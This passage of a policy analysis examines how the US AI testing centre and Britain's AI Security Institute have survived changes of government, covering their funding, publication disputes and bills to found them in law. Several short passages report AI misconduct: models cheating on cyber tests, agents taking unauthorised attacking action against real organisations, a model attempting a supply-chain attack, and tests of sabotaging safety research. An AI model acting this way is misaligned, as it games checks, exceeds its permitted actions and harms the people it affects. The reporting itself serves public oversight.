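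A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that report and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

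The centre did not go completely silent:

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Chinese models |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 8 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the British institute | Chinese model |
| After the September 2026 order | Draft practices for measuring how much AI increases people's abilities | Testing methods |
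| After the September 2026 order | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | Safety guidance |

The first of the July reports, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download) when it was released. The second, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a model released that same month. NIST includes the two guidance documents in a news list and is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

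The pause seems to have fallen mainly on reviews of American models, so *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, goes too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Much of the centre's work was probably confidential even before June. According to the Miami Herald, the centre announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the two public reports in the table from before the halt cover only a small part of that work.

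Security may justify some of the secrecy. A detailed account of what an unreleased model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker, whereas anyone can already download and test an open-weight model. But the GLM-5.2 assessment compares that model's hacking ability with a named Anthropic model's, so the administration evidently does not keep every such result secret. The centre could also publish its methods and a general judgement of a model's safeguards without describing specific weaknesses.

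Members of both parties complained. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June and asked it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but argued that published results help other researchers and expose weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 12 days later, though nothing shows that his letter had any effect.

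In August, Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan required it to study both. He asked why, and also why the department had removed details of its testing agreements from its website.

### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

The centre's part in decisions shows its importance better than its job description does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that effectively forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Anthropic had at first given it to only about 40 organisations. The department lifted the controls by the end of the month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans, according to the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар»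 ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026).

Transformer's account suggests that the centre's tests had little influence, even though the question was technical, the centre's own department was formally taking the decision, and the centre's staff seem to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic withdrew it. Transformer repeats a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which includes Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House staff secretary, but not Fall. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and government officials.

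Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pushed to restore access. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Cairncross was also holding technical meetings, so a White House office was doing something close to the centre's job.

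The centre may have been too far from the people who made the decision, in which case moving its experts into the White House could put test results in front of those people before they choose. Or the officials involved may have been fighting over economic and political interests, and would have paid no more attention to an adviser in the same building. The public accounts fit the second explanation slightly better, because they describe personal access and competing interests far more than disagreement over test results. However, Lutnick must have had some basis for accepting Anthropic's security plans, and the centre's staff may have supplied part of it in private.

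The centre was also marginal to other decisions that summer. Transformer reports that the centre had only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. The announcement named several federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, but not the centre.

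### A new name, an accord and a task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This renaming, unlike the one in 2025, does not seem to have given the centre a new task. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

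Trump also asked leading AI companies that month to police themselves under a voluntary accord. By early November the administration had not said how it would check that they were complying. The centre is an obvious candidate for the job because it already has agreements that let its staff test companies' models before and after release. In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to these agreements and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Monitoring the accord would give the White House a practical reason to keep the centre, but the centre would still depend on companies' cooperation, and its staff would have to judge the same companies they are supposed to help.

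On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. Trump also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI. The centre could contribute to both efforts, but the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

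By the autumn, the administration had given several other bodies work that overlapped with the centre's. That overlap could endanger the centre, as similar overlap did Canada's Science Council and the Office of Technology Assessment. An official who wanted to close the centre could now point to the NSA's classified tests and Clayton's task force.

The accounts of the centre's move towards the White House come from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April. A White House official attributed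 the move to poor coordination with Commerce.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Neither account includes a written order or makes clear whether the three people were changing jobs or only getting new bosses. The centre is small, so if all three senior people leave while the director's post is vacant, the remaining staff may have nobody with enough authority to defend a test result. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who approved or blocked a report.

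### Prominence and money

Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The money would help because the centre now has testing agreements with five companies rather than two, but its regular funding in November 2026 was still $10 million a year, the same as its reported starting budget in 2024.

The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. The loan explains why sources give different comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press puts the centre's regular budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer includes the loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's. Both comparisons imply British spending of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British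 institute has more than three times the staff.

There is no evidence yet that the White House has made up any of this difference. Calls for more money have come mainly from elsewhere. For example, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more support, and members of Congress have drafted bills to establish it in law and increase its budget. The larger agreements of May 2026 are the best evidence that closeness to the White House has helped, since Commerce announced them soon after Lutnick reportedly invited the White House officials in. But the department then removed the details from its website without explanation, and the companies may have agreed mainly because of the alarm over Mythos.

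It may be too soon to judge. The three officials' move became public only in October, and the federal government does not rewrite a budget in two months. A president worried about AI could still decide that the centre needs five times as many testers, and an office reporting to Cairncross and Kratsios would be well placed to ask for them. But in the roughly six months after the two began to help manage it, the centre gained responsibilities without any reported increase in its yearly funding.

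### Altered, withheld or ignored

Critics fear that officials will change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the president or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. A president's staff would find it hard to keep politics out of a report on a company that had just quarrelled with the president or was a valuable ally.

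No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but there is good evidence that officials have withheld some. The people who would supervise the centre's staff are also the most involved in the secrecy. Cairncross helped to stop the public reports. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. In a letter from Cairncross's office, the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

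Industry pressure does not explain the secrecy well. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before news of the halt broke. That does not prove it wanted the reports published, since a company might welcome private testing but dislike public criticism. The missing results on Chinese censorship fit the critics' theory even less well, because no American AI company had an obvious reason to hide them.

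Being ignored may endanger the US centre more than being censored. Transformer notes that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported its discoveries privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether a tester found nothing or found a serious flaw and told only the government. This makes it hard for Congress to know whether the centre deserves more money.

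An institute can be close to the head of government and still have its findings made public. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute's findings appear in companies' documents. The US centre lacks a firm rule about what it may publish and who can block publication.

### Survival with a partial loss of function

The centre has survived but has lost part of its function. It still tests models, writes guidance and employs experts whom companies respect. However, it has had no permanent director since July, officials outside NIST have a say in its management, and it apparently cannot publish reviews of the most important American models.

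How serious the loss is depends on whom the centre is supposed to inform. Secret findings could still be useful if the president's advisers read and acted on them. Those advisers do not seem to have relied much on the tests during the June dispute, which involved the only major decision that outsiders can follow in some detail. Outside researchers and the public have clearly lost something, because they have no other way to see the results.

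White House attention probably makes closure less likely while Trump is president, because his officials would be closing a body they now help to run. It did not protect the centre's first choice of director or its public reports, and the same officials caused some of the damage. The protection may also end with this administration. The next president takes office in January 2029, when the centre will be in its sixth year and entering adolescence, a risky period for organisations. A Democratic successor might want to restore Biden's institute, or might prefer to start again because the centre had spent years reporting to Trump's staff.

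## How Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts have lasted

Like the US centre, Britain's AI Security Institute was very young when a government of the opposing party inherited it, renamed it and kept it open. But it has several times the US centre's money and staff, and it still publishes tests of American companies' best models.

### From taskforce to part of a ministry

The institute grew out of a taskforce on advanced AI that began work in April 2023 under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. That year Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, quotes him recalling that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". He announced the institute in November 2023 at an international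 summit on AI safety.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, when the institute was eight months old. The institute continued testing, and before the end of the year it and its US counterpart had published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name, though the OECD dates the change to January. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026, so the institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties.

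The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has an advisory board and a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. But because it is part of the department, ministers could merge it with another team or close it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

### Money, staff and directors

According to the AI Security Institute's website, it receives £66 million a year and has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. DSIT has set aside £240 million for it in the research budget for the four years to 2029–30, according to the department's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*. That averages £60 million a year, about 9 per cent less than £66 million before inflation, though the institute may also get money from other budgets.

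In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year. The Star's total of £360 million equals the sum of the two awards, but its article came out in May, before the second one, so the figure probably includes money from earlier years.

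The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and has more than 100 now, so most of them probably joined under Labour. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is very high for the civil service but very low for the field. Many turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay permanently, so the institute has to keep recruiting.

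The institute's leaders have changed often. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. Henry de Zoete had the job by September, and by November he shared it with Nate Burnikell, as their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows. Jade Leung, who was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both jobs for personal reasons at the end of September. She became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

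The AI Security Institute kept publishing while it lost its director and chief technology officer within a few months, a loss that could cripple a small centre. The effects on recruitment and on its influence in Downing Street would take longer to appear.

### What the new name changed

Critics argue that the new name narrowed the institute's subject. In the 2023 founding paper, the UK government planned for the institute to study bias, discrimination and privacy, as well as weapons and loss of control. The OECD says the new name broadened the subject by adding criminal and hostile uses of AI. Both could be right, since an institute can take on new subjects while dropping old ones.

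The titles on the AI Security Institute's blog are a rough guide to its work. Since the renaming, it has published work on whether chatbots mislead voters, how models flatter their users and how AI affects productivity at work. It has also published a good deal on loss of control, including tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. None of these titles mentions bias or discrimination, but neither do any from the year before the renaming. Titles can miss a lot, but these suggest that the institute already focused mainly on other subjects before it was renamed.

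The critics therefore seem right that the institute pays little attention to fairness, but the new name may not be the cause. The record does not support any fear that "security" pushed out research on AI systems that escape human control. The US centre's list of focus areas is a better example of such a shift.

Labour had kept the institute open for seven months before renaming it, so the new name cannot be why the institute survived the election. The name may have helped in later budget negotiations, and perhaps in Washington, where the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety.

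### Skilled staff

A common explanation for the institute's survival is that companies and security agencies want to work with its technical staff. In spring 2026, its red team, which attacks models to expose their weaknesses, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

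The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. A minister who wanted to close it would probably have to answer objections from intelligence officials, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had no such defenders.

This explains why the institute still exists in 2026 better than it explains why it survived the 2024 election. At that point it had a few dozen researchers and had published its first technical results only two months earlier, so a new government could have closed it with fairly little loss.

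### Voluntary access and the American request

Critics also point out that the institute relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing, because it cannot compel them to. According to The Star, its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, but the institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Companies may well explain some of their methods and keep the most valuable ones secret.

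Despite this dependence, the institute has published findings that could embarrass its partners. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capabilities. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it holds back worse findings.

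The most serious interruption came in late September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was one of two times within a month that the company did not submit a model.

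The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. The institute was without some models for longer, because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared.

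The institute kept working during the gap, and its report on GPT-6 Astra came out four days after news of the request. It can still test a model after release, but any warning to the company then comes when the public already has the model. The institute's technical reputation and the British government's support did not prevent the interruption. They may have helped to end it, although the Trump administration was also becoming more worried about AI that autumn.

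Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute do more work that does not depend on early access. Other national institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, the institute's free software for testing models. The institute could also help set the requirements for certifying British firms that test AI. These firms would then have a commercial reason to defend it, much as arts organisations had a reason to defend the US National Endowment for the Arts. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, and certification would take the institute well beyond its present job.

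### Support from both main parties

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute's existence was "credit to Rishi Sunak", and called the institute "a global asset" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Politicians often praise a former opponent's work when they lose nothing by it, so the extra staff and money under Labour are better evidence of support.

This explanation fits the timing best, because Labour kept the institute before it had much money or a strong reputation. But Greasley and Hanretty's evidence suggests that surviving one change of government is unremarkable in Britain, so the institute's survival in 2024 may simply have been the normal outcome.

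Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet faced a prime minister who wanted to close it. The next general election must take place by August 2029, when the institute will be in its sixth year. Its four-year budget runs out in March 2030, so a hostile government elected in 2029 could decline to renew the budget and would not need to cut it.

Burnham has meanwhile made the institute much more prominent. The day before he spoke to the MPs, its directors wrote to him that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. He quoted the letter to the committee and had it published. The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to reach an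 agreement on AI safety.

All this gives the prime minister strong reasons to protect the institute. It also ties the institute to one politician's main international project, and a successor who thought the warnings were exaggerated might hold the letter against the institute. The US centre faces a similar risk because it is close to the White House.

Burnham's government has also set up an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Leung advises on security. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as its head. The taskforce could be a useful ally at the centre of government, or it could take over some of the institute's advisory role.

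### Money promised for several years

A four-year budget lets the institute hire people and plan research beyond the next annual vote. The budget period began in April 2026, so it does not explain why the institute survived the 2024 election. The budget is partly a result of the support from ministers that had already kept the institute open.

The money is also less secure than an endowment, because DSIT agrees its funding with the Treasury and Parliament every year and a later government could change its plans. The £240 million is about 0.4 per cent of the ministry's research budget for the four years, so cutting it would save very little. But the Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it was cheap too.

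Still, the British institute has a better funding arrangement than the US centre, whose regular budget has not grown. A minister could not take the institute's money before 2030 without breaking a published commitment, which journalists and opposition MPs would notice.

### Published results, including a failure

The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, and in December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. Publishing lets people outside government judge the quality of its work. Publishing alone does not keep an institution open, since the Office of Technology Assessment published a great deal and still closed. The US centre has survived with far fewer public results. Publishing probably does more to prevent a loss of function than to prevent closure.

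In 2026 the institute also had to disclose a failure of its own. During a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute described the security changes it had made, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

In Carpenter and Lewis's model, news of a serious failure moves a public body closer to closure. Here, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million the day after the analysis came out. Ministers had presumably settled the figure earlier, but they did not withdraw it. The institute's openness may have limited the damage. The failure was also an example of the danger the institute was set up to study, so it strengthened the case for the research while raising doubts about the researchers. A second incident might get a less generous response.

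### Different designs in Europe, Japan and Canada

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Many borrowed from the British institute. Leung, for example, visited Australia's government in 2025, and Australia opened its own institute the following year. But others differ widely in where they are housed and what they can make companies do.

| Body | Where it sits | Main work | Power over companies |
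|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | A ministry | Testing and research | None |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Supervising makers of general-purpose AI models | Can demand information; the Commission can impose fines |
| AI Safety Institute, Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Guidance on testing and coordination between ministries | None |
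| Canadian AI Safety Institute | The federal innovation ministry | Research, much of it through outside bodies | None |

The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise, and regulators tend to outlast advisory bodies. In a dispute like the one in September, a company with a legal duty to answer the office could not refuse simply by citing a request from Washington, although it could delay releasing a model in Europe. But regulation also gives large companies a reason to lobby against the office, whereas the British institute mostly offers them free testing.

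Japan put its institute inside an agency that already had offices, administrators and a long record in computer security. This makes the institute cheap to run and gives it some distance from ministers, but the agency could also absorb it without publicly announcing a closure. Japan has changed prime minister at least twice since the institute opened in February 2024, but the same party has led the government throughout, so the institute has not had to work under a government led by its founders' opponents.

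Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is perhaps a twelfth of the British institute's yearly budget. Much of the research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists at universities. If the government closed the institute's small central office, some of those researchers could continue with other money. But an institute with few staff of its own to test AI models has less to offer AI companies and security agencies, so the government might lose little by closing it.

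The British, Japanese and Canadian institutes all seem to have survived their early years, so we cannot tell from them which design lasts longest. The British institute may have lasted because of its large technical staff, but the other two have survived with much smaller ones, so a large staff is probably not necessary to survive the first two or three years under a friendly government. Staff size matters more for whether an institute can do serious tests.

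### What the international network can do

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By February 2026 its name had changed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes". The new name describes a technical forum and may make membership easier for governments that dislike the word "safety".

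The network's members run joint tests and try to agree on good methods. In 2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to work on best practice. This joint work is a cheap way for a small institute to get expertise it could not afford alone. A threatened member could also tell its ministers that closure would leave the country with no say in testing methods, though that argument might persuade a foreign ministry more than a finance ministry.

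The network would find it hard to do much more in an emergency. It has no say over a member's budget, and its members are mostly government employees who would need permission to criticise another government. It could also act too late, as EPTA did when it sent its letter about the Danish board after the parties had made their deal. To be more useful, the AI network would need to learn of threats early and have supporters ready who are free to speak out, such as university researchers who have taken part in its tests.

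The September dispute suggests that institutes cannot fully rely on such ties. The British and American institutes had signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them, and both countries belonged to the network. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. The White House still asked American companies to keep their new models from the British institute.

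## Does a founding law protect an institution?

Neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the US centre has a founding law, so a later government could close either one without asking the legislature. Some members of Congress want to give the US centre a founding law so that the executive branch could not lawfully abolish it alone. The Office of Technology Assessment closed 31 years ago even though it had such a law, which is still in force.

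### Permission to spend and money to spend

A US public body usually depends on two kinds of law. Authorisation permits the body and its spending, and appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. A new body typically goes through these steps:

1. A committee that specialises in the subject writes a bill that creates the body, sets its tasks and permits spending up to a stated sum.
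2. Both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. The body now exists in law but has no money.
3. Separate appropriations committees propose an actual sum for the coming year.
4. Both chambers agree on a sum, which can be far below the permitted amount or zero, and the president signs that law too.
5. Congress repeats steps 3 and 4 every year.

The two processes can easily run on different schedules. The House Appropriations Committee finished the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), which funds the Commerce Department for fiscal 2027, on 15 May 2026. The current House bill to found the centre in law came a month later. Congress had already been paying for the centre without such a law, for the third year in a row according to FedScoop.

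The Office of Technology Assessment had the opposite problem after 1995, when it still had a founding law but no money. Its opponents had kept its funding out of a spending bill that Congress was going to pass anyway, which was easier than getting both chambers and the president to agree to a new law repealing the 1972 Act. An institution that depends on yearly appropriations needs its supporters to secure funding every year, and a single loss can close it.

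The surviving law does make the office easier to revive. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could reopen it by appropriating money and reappointing its governing board and outside advisory council. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6.0 million, about a quarter of its last full budget without adjusting for inflation, but the final act, which needed the Senate's agreement, gave it nothing. Supporters have not needed a new law since 1995, but they still have not secured the funding to reopen the office.

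### How much longer protected bodies last

The best evidence that founding laws help comes from Lewis's *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). The paper uses nearly the same data on federal bodies as his earlier work on political turnover. Only 42 per cent of the bodies began with a statute. Presidents and departments created the rest by executive order, departmental order or reorganisation plan.

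Bodies that presidents create alone tend to stay under presidential control, a point for which Lewis draws on *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), his work with William Howell. Bodies with features that limit the president's influence are much more likely to be based on a statute. The growing number of bodies without one has made it easier for presidents to reorganise and close parts of the government.

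Lewis tested whether such protective features go with a longer life. In his main model, the chance that a body survives to age *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 1 − Φ[(ln *t* − *u*)/σ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is about 1.39, and *u* is the sum of the effects of the body's features. A founding statute adds 0.49 to *u*, which multiplies the median lifetime by exp(0.49), or about 1.6. If a body without a statute has an even chance of lasting ten years, the same body with a statute would have a chance of about 64 per cent. This is a useful gain, but a centre with those odds would still have more than one chance in three of closing within ten years.

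| Feature | Added to *u* | Median lifetime multiplied by | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | 0.49 | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| No normal review of its budget by the president's budget office | 1.41 | 4.1 | About 60 per cent, against 20 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 | About 35 per cent, against 25 |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 | More than double |

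A fifth feature, protection from the president's power to reorganise the government, had the largest estimated effect, but the estimate is unreliable because only one protected body ended. Presidents also lost that power in the 1980s.

Some of the other estimates need caution too. The one for fixed terms only just reaches Lewis's loosest threshold for statistical significance, and falls short of it in two of his checks. Most of the bodies that escaped normal budget review were government corporations such as the railway company Amtrak, which differ from a testing centre in many other ways. In a second model, bodies run by a board or commission had about twice the risk of ending, though fixed terms and party balance more than offset this.

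The Office of Technology Assessment is on Lewis's list of bodies outside normal budget review. It also had a founding statute, a director with a term of up to six years, and a board split equally between the parties. On paper it was among the best protected bodies in the data. But Lewis chose to study features that limit presidents' influence, and the office's opponents were in Congress.

### Does the law cause survival?

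Congress is more likely to pass a founding law for a body that many members want, and such a body would probably last longer even without the law. So the law might be a sign of support and do little to protect the body.

To address this objection, Lewis controlled for the kind of work each body did and for whether one party controlled the government when it began. When he also compared bodies founded in the same year, the effect of a statute became slightly larger. But he had no measure of how strongly a body's clients supported it, which he says would have been the ideal control. The factor of 1.6 may therefore exaggerate how much a statute would help a body with few supporters.

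Lewis argues that design matters in its own right. Fixed terms and party balance do not make closure legally harder, but bodies with these features seem to last longer even after he accounts for the founding statute. He thinks this is because presidents cannot pull such bodies far from what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. His explanation is plausible, but Congress may also reserve party-balanced boards for work that both parties already value.

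Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, reduced the problem by studying 63 New Deal federal organisations with similar origins. All began in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, during the same economic crisis and under a Congress controlled by the same party. Sixteen still existed in 2007.

Organisations with a founding law had no survival advantage once the study accounted for the type of work, later political changes and other design features. In the fullest model, their estimated risk of ending was about 40 per cent higher than that of the comparison group. In the unadjusted figures, the 25 organisations that Congress created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and the others 22.8. The eight that began with an executive or departmental order lasted only 8.5 years.

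That result is too uncertain to refute Lewis. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half the comparison group's risk to four times that risk. In Lewis's hazard model, the risk with a statute is 54 per cent of the risk without one, which is just inside that interval, although his comparison group is different. The New Deal study is better at ruling out differences in the politics of founding, but it covers too few organisations to measure a moderate effect. Together, the two studies make it likely that a founding law gives modest protection and very unlikely that it guarantees survival.

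Boin and colleagues also found that having a board and being independent of other departments each raised an organisation's risk of ending at first, then lowered it after about six years. They advise founders to leave an organisation room to adapt, because nobody can design one that is safe at every age.

### The bill to found the US centre in law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with four cosponsors, including Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

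The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, which would change the US centre's name again. The centre would test American and foreign models, help to write voluntary standards and compare American AI with that of adversaries. It would have no power to regulate. Before approving the bill, the committee agreed that the centre should also study trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously.

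Obernolte's main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would permit $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre now receives. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he accepted that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman said the centre should perhaps get more than the proposed amendments would allow, but he did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

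The withdrawal did the centre limited harm, because the amendment would only have raised the maximum funding allowed. The appropriations committees would still have decided how much the centre received. A higher limit would mainly have helped the centre's supporters argue for more money in later years.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on expert staff. The bill would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 scientists and engineers outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. The secretary could hire other staff on ordinary terms, so the limit would not cap the centre's total size. It could still matter a great deal, because AI companies compete for the same people and Britain's institute already has more than 100 technical staff.

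Under its sunset clause, the law would expire five years after it took effect. If the bill became law early in 2027, the centre's legal basis would end early in 2032, during the centre's ninth year and partway through the last year of permitted spending. Commerce might be able to keep the centre going without a law, as it does now, but opponents could treat the expiry as a decision by Congress that the centre had finished its job. Eleven of the New Deal organisations had sunset clauses, and Boin and colleagues found no significant link between such a clause and an early end, which is mildly reassuring.

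### The wider package and the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also included a founding law for the centre near the start of a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The same draft would block states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

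The proposed three-year preemption of state AI laws drew immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it a "generational mistake". Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it because of the preemption. Neither group objected to the centre. A separate bill keeps the centre out of that dispute, though a larger package might have a better chance of getting time on the House floor.

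The FRONTIER Act is a second bill from the same draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the auditors.

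If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would regulate the companies whose models its centre tests. The centre's bill would address part of this problem by barring any American government body from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it. That would reassure companies that volunteer their models, but it could also leave the regulator unable to act on a danger that government testers had found, unless the regulator learned of it some other way.

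Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in late August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

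### Britain and the European Union

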